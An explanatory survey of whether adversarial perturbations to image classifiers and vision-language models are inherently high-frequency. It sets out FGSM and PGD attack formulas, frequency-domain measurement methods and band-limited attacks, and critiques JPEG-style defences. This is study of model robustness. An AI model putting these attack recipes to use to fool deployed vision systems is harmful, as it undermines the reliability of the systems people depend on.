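# Are adversarial perturbations inherently high-frequency?

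## Adversarial perturbations, spatial frequency and the claim that links them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "ostrich". Researchers have often described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, meaning noise that changes sharply from one pixel to the next, and some have designed defences based on that description.

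*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for images altered to fool a classifier. The changes to its photographs were so small that the paper magnified them tenfold to display them, yet AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph shown an ostrich. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

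### How an attack finds a perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Most later attacks fix the permitted size first and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write the problem as a constrained maximisation:

max L(h(x + δ; θ), y)  subject to  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

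Here x is the image, y its correct label, h the network with weights θ, and δ the perturbation. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed size of δ, and p selects the norm used to measure that size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, common for small images, each colour value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74.

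The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needs only one step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the whole budget in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x; θ), y))

If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within the same L∞ budget could increase it more. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph using ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image as GoogLeNet encodes it.

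Real networks are not linear, so the best direction shifts as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the step as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(x(t); θ), y)) )

The projection Π keeps the result within the budget. For an L∞ budget, it resets any pixel value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. PGD became the standard white-box attack, meaning one with full access to the model. A black-box attacker can only query the model, and a transfer attack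 uses perturbations made on a different model.

### Images as sums of waves

If an image consists of vertical stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly from left to right, its spatial frequency is the number of complete bright-dark cycles that fit across it. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one bright and one dark, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, or half a cycle per pixel. Low frequencies carry the coarse structure of a scene, and high frequencies carry fine detail and texture. Whether a given number of cycles counts as high depends on the size of the image. Sixteen cycles is the finest pattern that an image 32 pixels wide can hold, but a fairly coarse one at 224 pixels.

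Every digital image is a sum of such waves, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes how much of each wave it contains. For a row of N pixels with values xₙ, numbered from 0, the coefficient of wave k is

D(k) = λₖ Σₙ xₙ cos( (2n + 1)kπ / 2N )

where λₖ is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) for every other k. The coefficient at k = 0 reflects the average brightness, and larger k means a faster wave. For a whole image the transform runs along both rows and columns and yields a grid of coefficients with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that this scaling preserves length: the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. That total is the energy, and the spectrum is its division among the frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) does a similar job with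 sines as well as cosines, and plots of it usually put the lowest frequencies in the centre.

Two perturbations of a four-pixel row, (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1), each change every pixel by 1, so both have an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 length of 2. The DCT places 85% of the energy of the first at k = 1, the slowest wave, and 15% at k = 3, the fastest. For the second, the shares are reversed. Both fit the same L∞ and L2 budgets, so nothing in the definition of an adversarial perturbation favours low or high frequencies. Any bias towards one or the other has to come from the model, the data or the attack.

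Filtering means transforming an image, setting some coefficients to zero and transforming it back. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies and a high-pass filter only the high ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues severely filtered photographs, then trained and tested classifiers on the results. The low-pass versions looked like blobs of colour, but a classifier still labelled over 30% of them correctly. The high-pass versions were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled their contrast, yet accuracy on them reached 50%. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain usable information about the class, some of it in detail that people can hardly see.

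The energy of a photograph is much less evenly spread across frequencies. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (Field, 1987) analysed six outdoor scenes from England and Greece. The amplitude of the waves fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so their power, the square of the amplitude, fell roughly as 1/f². *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews later measurements that agree. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, which gives low frequencies more of the energy. It is less clear why the fall follows this particular law. Proposed explanations include the similar statistics of scenes at every scale, the presence of edges, and the distribution of the sizes and distances of objects. Field notes exceptions such as the night sky and a field of grass.

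When power falls as 1/f², each octave (doubling of frequency) holds roughly equal energy. A 224-pixel image spans about seven octaves, so the top one, from 56 to 112 cycles, holds about a seventh of the energy, leaving aside average brightness and the corners of the frequency grid. But that octave contains about three quarters of all the waves, so white noise, which has equal energy in every wave, would have about three quarters of its energy there. When a study describes perturbations as "higher" in frequency than natural images, they may therefore have no bias toward high frequencies.

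### The datasets and the two kinds of training

Studies of this question often use five datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, and CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of it.

| Dataset | Usual input size (pixels) | Classes | Highest frequency (cycles per image) |
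|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, greyscale | 10 | 14 |
| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 | 16 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64, colour | 200 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour (after cropping) | 1,000 | 112 |

Standard training, also called natural training, adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss on unmodified images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on perturbed images instead. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, an inner maximisation finds the worst δ within the budget for each training image, usually with PGD, and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights against those perturbed images:

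min over θ of the average of [ max L(h(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ within the budget ]

The resulting models are harder to fool, but far from immune. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against their strongest attack.

### The claim, and why it seemed plausible

Yin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that adversarial perturbations were commonly hypothesised to lie mainly at high frequencies. In 2021, Maiya and colleagues called this idea a common misconception. Nie, Zhang and colleagues still use it in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), where they write that perturbations "inherently gravitate" towards middle and high frequencies, based on evidence from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They add that training data, training method and architecture shape this preference, which is hard to reconcile with the word "inherently".

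The idea that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency had some reasonable grounds. People barely notice the perturbations, and many look like grain when magnified. Guo and colleagues observed that attacks which search the full space of pixels almost exclusively produce small changes scattered across the image. Early defences that removed fine detail by blurring or JPEG-compressing the input also seemed to work. Maiya and colleagues think that researchers first inferred the idea from how hard the perturbations are to see, and that the defences then appeared to confirm it, mostly in experiments on CIFAR-10.

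The argument that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency because people can't see them is weak, since it assumes that people readily see low-frequency changes. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) makes the more modest claim that high-frequency changes often escape human eyes, which is true but does not rule out invisible changes at other frequencies. A wave of any frequency is invisible if it is faint enough. Simoncelli and Olshausen also report that human contrast sensitivity fits the product of two filters, one that boosts fine detail to offset the 1/f fall in natural scenes and one that suppresses fine detail to remove noise. The first filter rises with frequency and the second falls, so their product peaks at intermediate frequencies, and very gradual changes in brightness are hard to see too.

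High-frequency perturbations are not always imperceptible, and low-frequency ones are not always visible. Guo and colleagues made low-frequency perturbations that were imperceptible on the photograph and showed smooth patterns only when viewed in isolation. *SRAP* (2026), which describes a defence against face-swapping software, reports that fine-grained PGD patterns on face images can stay visible even though the budget limits the change to every pixel. However, Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed a much larger budget to do the same damage, and at that size wavy marks appeared in the picture. This result would not hold for a model that responds more strongly to low frequencies than CLIP does.

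### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency can mean that most of a perturbation's energy lies at high frequencies, that models are most sensitive to high frequencies, or that an attack needs high frequencies to succeed.

A small linear classifier shows how the answers can differ. Suppose its score depends on the strength of one slow wave, with weight 1, and one fast wave, with weight 3. The classifier is then three times as sensitive to the fast wave, and the most efficient L2 perturbation, which is proportional to the weights, puts 90% of its energy there. An attacker can also change the decision using only the slow wave, but this takes a longer perturbation. The margin, as researchers use the term, is the length of the smallest perturbation within a given set of directions that changes the decision. Here it is about 3.2 times as large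 for the slow wave alone as for both waves together. If the attacker's budget covers that length, the attack can succeed without high frequencies, even though they dominate the energy of the most efficient perturbation.

In this toy case, the energy at least follows the sensitivity. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, rely on the same connection when they use the spectrum of PGD perturbations to estimate which frequencies a network depends on. In the ImageNet networks they tested, the energy rose towards the high frequencies. The inference is sensible when an attack can use any frequency freely, but it fails when the way the attack is built limits which frequencies it can use. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes perturbations made through an image generator. Their energy is concentrated near zero frequency,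 while the energy of perturbations from two attacks that work directly on pixels spreads to higher frequencies. Yin and colleagues had already warned that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them.

Testing whether adversarial perturbations need high frequencies requires an experiment that prevents the attacker from using them. Yin and colleagues expected such attacks to succeed against standard-trained networks, because their CIFAR-10 model made errors under added waves of almost every frequency. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a direct test on vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD had high success rates both when confined to low frequencies and when confined to high ones. That budget is fairly large, however, and the results of Nie and colleagues on CLIP suggest that low-frequency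 attacks become much less effective at smaller budgets.

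## How the frequency content of a perturbation is measured

Researchers have measured the frequency content of adversarial perturbations in at least six ways, and the same perturbation can look high-frequency on one measure and evenly spread on another. The average spectrum of the perturbation δ and its change relative to the clean image show where the energy lies. The Fourier heat map and the spectrum of the gradient show which frequencies the model is sensitive to. The success rate of a band-limited attack and the margin within a band show what an attacker can do with only part of the spectrum.

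White noise is a useful check on these measures because its spectrum is flat. If a measure makes white noise look high-frequency, it will do the same to many perturbations.

### The average spectrum of δ

The most direct approach is to transform δ itself and average the result over many images. Yin and colleagues compute, for each frequency (i, j),

S(i, j) = average of |F(δ)[i, j]|

where F is the DFT and the average runs over the PGD perturbations that made the model misclassify an image. This is an average of amplitudes. Other studies use power, which exaggerates peaks: a wave with three times the amplitude has nine times the power. Shao and colleagues also keep only successful perturbations. That makes sense if the aim is to study what changes a decision, but it means that the images behind the average differ from model to model. For a model that is hard to fool, only the easiest images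 remain.

White noise looks flat on a two-dimensional map of S, but reducing the map to a curve or a single number can make it look high-frequency, because an image has many more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. The DCT of a 32×32 image has 1,024 coefficients, and the lowest 8×8 block contains 64 of them. A perturbation with a flat spectrum therefore has only 6.25% of its energy in that block and about 94% outside it, even though its energy is not concentrated at high frequencies. For a 224×224 image, the lowest 64 coefficients would hold about 0.13%.

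A common way to get a curve is to group the waves into rings by their distance from zero frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, add up the power in each ring and divide by the total:

P(k) = (1 / P_total) · Σ |F(u, v)|²  over all (u, v) at distance k

Summing the power in each ring gives a rising line for white noise, because larger rings contain more waves. Within a disc of radius 112 cycles per image, the octave from 56 to 112 contains 75% of the energy of white noise, since the inner disc of radius 56 has a quarter of the area. The octave from 28 to 56 contains 19%, and everything below 28 contains the remaining 6%. Averaging the power in each ring instead gives a horizontal line. The top octave then takes up 50% of the area under the line, because it covers half of the frequency axis.

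Shao and colleagues write in their results that they summed the power over each ring, but in their methods that they averaged it. Their curves rise towards high frequencies, which would show a preference for those frequencies if the power was averaged, but could come from white noise if it was summed. Their comparisons between networks are more reliable, because they applied the same procedure to each one.

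The boundary between "low" and "high" is also a matter of choice. To compare image corruptions such as fog and noise, Yin and colleagues use the ratio ‖H(δ)‖² / ‖δ‖², where H is a high-pass filter that keeps a 27×27 square of the 32×32 frequency grid. Krishnamachari and colleagues split the range up to half a cycle per pixel into three equal parts, and count everything above the second boundary as high. Maiya and colleagues number 64 frequencies from 0 to 63 and call 33 to 63 high. White noise scores very differently under these definitions:

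| What counts as high frequency | Share of white noise's energy |
|---|---|
| Everything outside the lowest 8×8 DCT coefficients of a 32×32 image | 94% |
| 56 to 112 cycles per image, with power summed over rings | 75% |
| The high-pass filter of Yin and colleagues | 71% |
| The top range of Krishnamachari and colleagues | 65% |
| Frequencies 33 to 63 of Maiya and colleagues | 48% |

Plotting choices can also mislead. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) averages the DFT magnitudes of L∞ perturbations and rescales each spectrum to run from 0 to 1. This makes the shapes easy to compare but stretches even a nearly flat spectrum over the full colour scale. Maiya and colleagues apply histogram equalisation to their maps, which spreads the values evenly over the available shades, so a reader can see which frequencies rank higher but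 not by how much.

### Units, and whole images versus blocks

The highest frequency an image can represent is 16 cycles per image for a 32-pixel image and 112 for a 224-pixel image, but in cycles per pixel it is 0.5 for both. Cycles per pixel are the natural unit for describing what a convolutional filter responds to, because the filter covers a fixed number of pixels. Cycles per image are better for describing how large a pattern is compared with the scene.

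Shao and colleagues study a band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which earlier research found critical for human object recognition. A CIFAR-10 image at its original size of 32 pixels cannot contain this band, because its frequencies stop at 16 cycles per image. In the study's 224-pixel images, the band corresponds to 1/8 to 1/4 of a cycle per pixel. The same range per pixel in a 32-pixel image is 4 to 8 cycles per image. "High frequency" can therefore refer to the same range per pixel on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but very different ranges per image.

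The transform can be applied to the whole image or, as in JPEG compression, to separate 8×8-pixel tiles. Yin et al., Shao et al. and Krishnamachari et al. apply the DFT to the whole image. Wang, Yang et al. (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, use the DCT of the input and do not mention tiles. Maiya et al. write their formulas for a whole image, but they use the 64 frequencies of the standard 8×8 tile, whatever the size of the image.

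The slowest non-constant wave in a tile completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, which is 2 cycles across an image 32 pixels wide and 14 across one 224 pixels wide. Much slower patterns end up mostly in coefficient 0, the average brightness of each tile, so a tile-based analysis of ImageNet can't separate most of a photograph's coarse structure into different frequencies.

The numbering follows a zigzag path through the tile, so the finest stripes in one direction are pattern 28 and the finest stripes in the other direction are pattern 35. The division at 32 therefore counts one as low-frequency and the other as high-frequency, although they differ only by a quarter turn.

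In a paper, "8×8" can refer to tiles of the image or to groups of DCT coefficients. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) uses 8×8 groups of coefficients from the DCT of the whole image. On ImageNet, the lowest-frequency group contains only waves of up to 3.5 cycles per image in each direction, all slower than the slowest non-constant wave in a tile.

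### Change relative to the clean image

Wang and colleagues divide the change in each coefficient by the coefficient of the clean image:

RCT = average of | (D(x + δ) − D(x)) / D(x) |

where D is the DCT. They computed this for 200 CIFAR-10 images. The numerator is just D(δ), so the measure is the spectrum of the perturbation divided by the spectrum of the image.

Since the amplitude of natural images falls roughly as 1/f, dividing a perturbation's amplitude by the image's scales it up roughly in proportion to f. If an image has a coefficient of 100 at 1 cycle and 6.25 at 16 cycles, a perturbation that adds 0.5 to both has a flat spectrum, but the relative change is 0.5% at 1 cycle and 8% at 16 cycles. Even a perturbation that favours low frequencies can look high-frequency by this measure. One that adds 2 at 1 cycle and 0.5 at 16 cycles has 16 times as much energy at 1 cycle, but the relative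 change is only 2% there, against 8% at 16 cycles.

The average is also sensitive to outliers. Individual coefficients of an image are often close to zero, especially at high frequencies, and dividing by them gives very large ratios. A few such images can dominate an average over 200 images.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, measure the percentage difference in amplitude, citing the power law that image amplitudes follow. They also measure phase, the position of each wave in the image, and report that the damage to both grows with frequency. A change of a given size shifts the phase of a weak wave more than that of a strong one, just as it changes the weak wave's amplitude by a larger percentage. Relative change suits their purpose because they want to restore attacked images and need to know at which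 frequencies the original content has survived. It is much less suitable as evidence that the perturbation itself has a high-frequency spectrum.

### Sensitivity: heat maps and gradients

For a Fourier heat map, researchers don't run an attack at all. Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time to the test images,

x + r · v · U(i, j)

where U(i, j) is a wave of L2 length 1 at frequency (i, j), v sets its size and r is +1 or −1 at random. They treat each colour channel independently and plot the error rate for every frequency. For CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 and 1,000 test images. These waves were more than twice as long as anything an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 could add.

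Every wave has the same norm v, so neither the number of waves nor the spectrum of the image biases the heat map. But the map measures average-case sensitivity. An attacker would choose the sign, position and colour of the wave for each image and combine many waves, and could succeed at a frequency where the map shows few errors. If v is large enough to make the model fail at every frequency, the map becomes uniform and hides any differences between frequencies. A map may also leave out high frequencies. The ImageNet maps of Yin and colleagues cover only the central 63×63 frequencies, which reach 31 cycles per image, little more than a quarter of the maximum of 112.

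Gradients give a more local measure of sensitivity. Maiya and colleagues compute

D( ∂y_max / ∂δ )

where y_max is the largest logit, the raw score the network gives its preferred class. They average this over the validation images while PGD attacks the model. A large value at some frequency means that a tiny change to that wave would change the score a lot.

Krishnamachari and colleagues prove that this interpretation is correct. The image can be written as x = A·c, where c is the list of its wave coefficients and A is the inverse transform. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to c is the adjoint of A applied to the gradient with respect to x. If A is unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, its adjoint equals its inverse, which is the forward transform. So the transform of the gradient with respect to x is the gradient with respect to the wave coefficients. This holds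 for the DFT and DCT when they are scaled to preserve length.

Their own version of the measure averages the three colour channels before the transform, which simplifies the calculation but loses some information. If the gradient contains a wave in red and the opposite wave in green, the two cancel in the average, even though an attacker could use both.

Wang and colleagues avoid gradients, which they consider unreliable as explanations, and instead remove one frequency from the clean image to see how far the score of a class drops:

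O(i) = h_c(x) − h_c(x without frequency i)

Here h_c is the score for class c. In a linear model, the drop equals the model's sensitivity to the wave times the amount of that wave in the image. This measure has the opposite bias to relative change. If the model were equally sensitive to all frequencies, the drop would tend to be largest at low frequencies, because photographs contain more low-frequency content.

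### The effect of the norm

An attack turns the gradient g = ∇ₓL into a perturbation, and how it does so depends on the norm. A single step of size α is

L2: δ = α · g / ‖g‖₂
L∞: δ = α · sign(g)

The L2 step is a scaled copy of the gradient, so its spectrum has the same shape. The L∞ step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, which changes the spectrum.

If the gradient is a pure cosine, its sign is a square wave, which equals

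(4/π) · ( cos t − (1/3) cos 3t + (1/5) cos 5t − … )

Taking the sign of a sine wave leaves 8/π², or 81%, of the energy at the original frequency. The other 19% goes to higher harmonics, including 9% at three times the original frequency and 3% at five times. On a pixel grid, a harmonic above half a cycle per pixel appears at a lower frequency instead. In a row of 32 pixels, the third harmonic of a 4-cycle wave is at 12 cycles, but the third harmonic of a 12-cycle wave would be at 36 cycles and appears at 4. The sign operation therefore spreads a concentrated spectrum in both directions, making a low-frequency gradient look higher in frequency and sometimes making a high-frequency one look lower. The sign of white noise is still white noise.

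This may be why Shao and colleagues found similar spectra for L∞ PGD, L2 PGD and FGSM. A spectrum that is already broad can't spread much further. The choice of norm should matter more when the gradient is strongly low-frequency.

Maiya and colleagues state that, by the chain rule, the DCT of their gradient is proportional to the DCT of δ. This doesn't follow, because the chain rule only relates the gradient in pixels to the gradient in waves, as in the proof above, and doesn't determine which perturbation an attacker builds from the gradient. The claim is exactly true only for a single L2 step along the same gradient. In PGD, δ is the sum of many steps taken at different points and trimmed to fit the budget, and under an L∞ norm each step uses the sign of the gradient.

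There is also a mismatch in what they differentiate. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

∇L = Σ_c (p_c − t_c) ∇z_c

where z_c is the logit of class c, p_c is its predicted probability, and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The factors (p_c − t_c) add up to zero. A wave that raises all logits equally would have a large effect on y_max but none on the loss, so PGD would have no reason to use it.

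A model's gradient spectrum can approximate the spectrum of the adversarial perturbations made against it. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the power spectra of L2 PGD perturbations closely matched the gradient spectra of the same models. Maiya and colleagues used an L∞ attack for their main maps but saw no divergent behaviour with L2. Their gradient maps are best read as maps of sensitivity, which usually resemble the spectrum of the perturbations but don't necessarily do so.

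### Attacks and margins within a band

To confine an attack to a band, Maiya and colleagues use a mask M that is 1 for permitted frequencies and 0 for all others, and filter the gradient before each step:

L2: δ_f = α · D⁻¹(D(g) ⊙ M) / ‖D(g) ⊙ M‖₂
L∞: δ_f = α · sign( D⁻¹(D(g) ⊙ M) )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Lower model accuracy on x + δ_f means greater vulnerability in that band. The L2 version stays within the band, but the L∞ version applies the sign operation after the filter, which creates new frequencies outside it. The paper acknowledges this and keeps the sign operation for compatibility with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

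*Same Answer, Different Representations* reverses the order:

δ(t+1) = Π( Proj_band( δ(t) + α · sign(g) ) )

Here the sign is taken first, then Proj_band removes everything outside the band, and Π enforces the L∞ budget. This leaves less energy outside the band, though Π can still add some if it clips individual pixels that exceed the budget. Scaling down the whole perturbation until it fits would keep it strictly within the band but weaken the attack.

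A fair comparison between bands also needs to give the attacker equally many values to choose in each. With 8×8 tiles, an attack on a single frequency can set one coefficient per tile and colour channel. A 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 16 tiles and a 224×224 ImageNet image has 784, so the attacker has 49 times as many values to choose on ImageNet. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, raise a related problem. A low-frequency attack could do well because it lacks high frequencies or because it has a smaller space to search. Comparing it with an attack on equally many randomly chosen frequencies would help to separate the two explanations.

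Some studies filter a perturbation after the attack has finished. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies low-pass and high-pass filters to PGD perturbations and then measures accuracy. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) combines the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the clean one. Because the DFT is linear, this gives the clean image plus a low-pass-filtered δ, so the two procedures are equivalent. Both are better than filtering the whole adversarial image, which removes content the model needs along with part of the perturbation.

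Filtering a finished perturbation is a much weaker test than running a band-limited attack. If δ has a flat spectrum and the filter keeps only the lowest 8×8 of its 32×32 DCT coefficients, δ retains 6.25% of its energy and a quarter of its length. The filtered perturbation may well fail to fool the model, but an attacker restricted to that band from the start could have used the whole perturbation budget there.

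The margin removes the need to choose a budget. For an image x and a set of directions S, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define it as

margin = min ‖δ‖₂  subject to δ ∈ S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

where F(x) is the class that the network predicts. They slide a window along the diagonal of the whole-image DCT, from low to high frequencies, and estimate the margin in each group with DeepFool. This attack repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. They chose it over PGD because PGD works with a fixed budget and doesn't look for the shortest perturbation. They also let pixel values leave the normal range, since their aim was to measure distances and not to produce realistic images.

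The margin within a set of directions S depends on how many directions S contains. If a linear classifier is equally sensitive to all D directions, a set of k directions contains k/D of its squared sensitivity, and restricting the perturbation to that set increases the margin by a factor of √(D/k). This factor is 4 for 64 of 1,024 coefficients, and 28 for 64 of the 50,176 coefficients in one channel of a 224×224 image. A large margin in a narrow band is therefore not evidence of special robustness at those frequencies. A window of fixed size works well because margins are comparable only between sets of equal size.

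The directions also have to line up with the patterns the model uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show this with artificial data in 100 dimensions, only one of which separates the two classes. A trained network's median margin was 2.5 along that dimension, 102 in a three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, and 28 in a random three-dimensional subspace that overlapped slightly with it. On real images, margins differed across DCT directions but not across those of a random basis. The DCT is thus a reasonable choice for photographs, but a flat margin curve could mean either that a model uses all frequencies or that its important patterns don't match the chosen groups of directions.

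### How the attack shapes the result

Yin and colleagues call studying the statistics of adversarial perturbations "not a well defined problem" because those statistics depend on the attacker's method. They blame this for many false claims about attack detection. A detector built around the typical spectrum of one attack may not work against another. They present their own spectra as a way to examine a common hypothesis, not as a description of all possible perturbations.

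The attack's design can change the spectrum even when the model stays the same, as with the generator-based perturbations of *Latent Transfer Attack*. Small details of PGD also matter. Shao and colleagues start PGD from uniform random noise between −ε and ε, which has a flat spectrum and a third of the energy of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full ε. Little of this noise should remain after many steps, but an attack that stops early could leave a flat component unrelated to the model.

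The warning applies most strongly to the average spectrum and to relative change, because both describe the output of a particular attack. Heat maps and gradients don't require an attack, although a gradient describes the model only near the image where researchers compute it. If a band-limited attack succeeds at low frequencies, a low-frequency adversarial perturbation exists, regardless of the algorithm that found it, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a better algorithm might have succeeded. For the same reason, the margins that DeepFool finds are only upper limits on the true margins.

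## The evidence for high frequencies, and the defences built on it

Several findings support the high-frequency claim. Attacks change an image's fine detail proportionally more than its coarse structure. Classifiers use fine detail that people can barely see, and attackers can exploit this. Compressing an attacked image often restores the correct label, and simple detectors can recognise many attacks from the image's spectrum alone. However, perturbations with a flat spectrum could also produce most of these findings.

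### Where attacks change an image most

Zifan Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on a VGG-19 network, using 200 CIFAR-10 images. Three were white-box: FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, SimBA, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. For all four, the relative change was largest at middle and high frequencies and very small at low ones.

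The agreement between such different attacks doesn't show where most of the perturbation's energy lies. The measure is relative to the clean image, so white noise would produce a similar map. The perturbations were also unusually large. The L∞ budget was 0.15 (about 38/255) for FGSM and PGD and 0.2 (51/255) for SimBA, while 8/255 is typical for CIFAR-10. The experiment used one network and one dataset of 32×32-pixel images, so it is weak evidence about larger photographs.

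The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect high-frequency attacks. It proves that the total change to the pixels is at least as large as the change to X₀, the zero-frequency coefficient of the DFT:

‖x − x′‖₁ ≥ |X₀ − X′₀|

Here x′ is the attacked image. The inequality holds for every coefficient, from the average brightness to the highest frequency, because each one is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, and so can't change by more than the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Since the bound is the same at every frequency, it doesn't support the inference by Zifan Wang and colleagues that low-frequency changes require more pixel distortion from the attacker.

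Their test of removing one frequency at a time from clean images provides better evidence, though it is evidence about the networks' sensitivity. The lowest frequency mattered most in every network, but a standard-trained ResNet relied more on middle and high frequencies than adversarially trained versions did. The clear contribution from fine detail is notable because this measure tends to favour low frequencies. However, they removed all waves of the same frequency together, and the middle groups contain the most waves.

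### Detail that classifiers use and people cannot see

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Haohan Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image and gave each part separately to a ResNet-18. They show eight test images for which the network labelled the high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely perceptible.

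They infer the vulnerability from this. If a prediction depends on detail that people can't see, an attacker can change that detail, and so the prediction, without anyone noticing. Their formal version starts from an image that gets a different label after low-pass filtering. The difference between the two versions is then a perturbation that changes the label and contains only high frequencies. The argument is correct if the perturbation budget is large enough to cover all the detail the filter removes. But it shows only that some high-frequency changes can fool a network, and leaves open whether low-frequency ones can too.

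The eight images are hand-picked, and other results in the paper point to low frequencies. Networks trained only on low frequencies reached 75% accuracy on ordinary images, while those trained only on high frequencies reached 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Some of this gap may arise because high-pass images look so different from ordinary ones.

A more direct test made the network less sensitive to high frequencies by smoothing the filters in its first layer. A convolutional filter responds weakly to high frequencies when its neighbouring weights are similar, so the test added to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours, multiplied by a constant ρ. With ρ = 1, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86% to 63%. An adversarially trained network kept 40% accuracy under the same attack. If the first layer's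 response to high frequencies were the main weakness, smoothing should have helped much more, although the later layers had no chance to adjust to the new filters.

### JPEG compression, blurring and denoising

If perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, removing fine detail should remove them. JPEG compression removes fine detail with little computation. It separates brightness from colour, lowers the resolution of the colour channels, applies the DCT to 8×8 tiles and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size fixed for its frequency. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies, where people notice errors less, so many of those coefficients become zero.

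Rounding also removes small changes at low frequencies. If the step is 10 and an attack raises a coefficient from 40 to 43, JPEG rounds it back to 40. If the attack raises it to 47, JPEG rounds it up to 50 and slightly enlarges the change. Whether the defence works should therefore depend on the size of the perturbation as well as its frequency.

The first results fit this. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an early ImageNet network with 58% accuracy on clean images. It then compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75.

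| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG restored about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget but only a sixth at the largest. As a control, the researchers took the change JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it at random and added it to the attacked image instead. Accuracy was then 7%, so arbitrary noise of the same size did not help.

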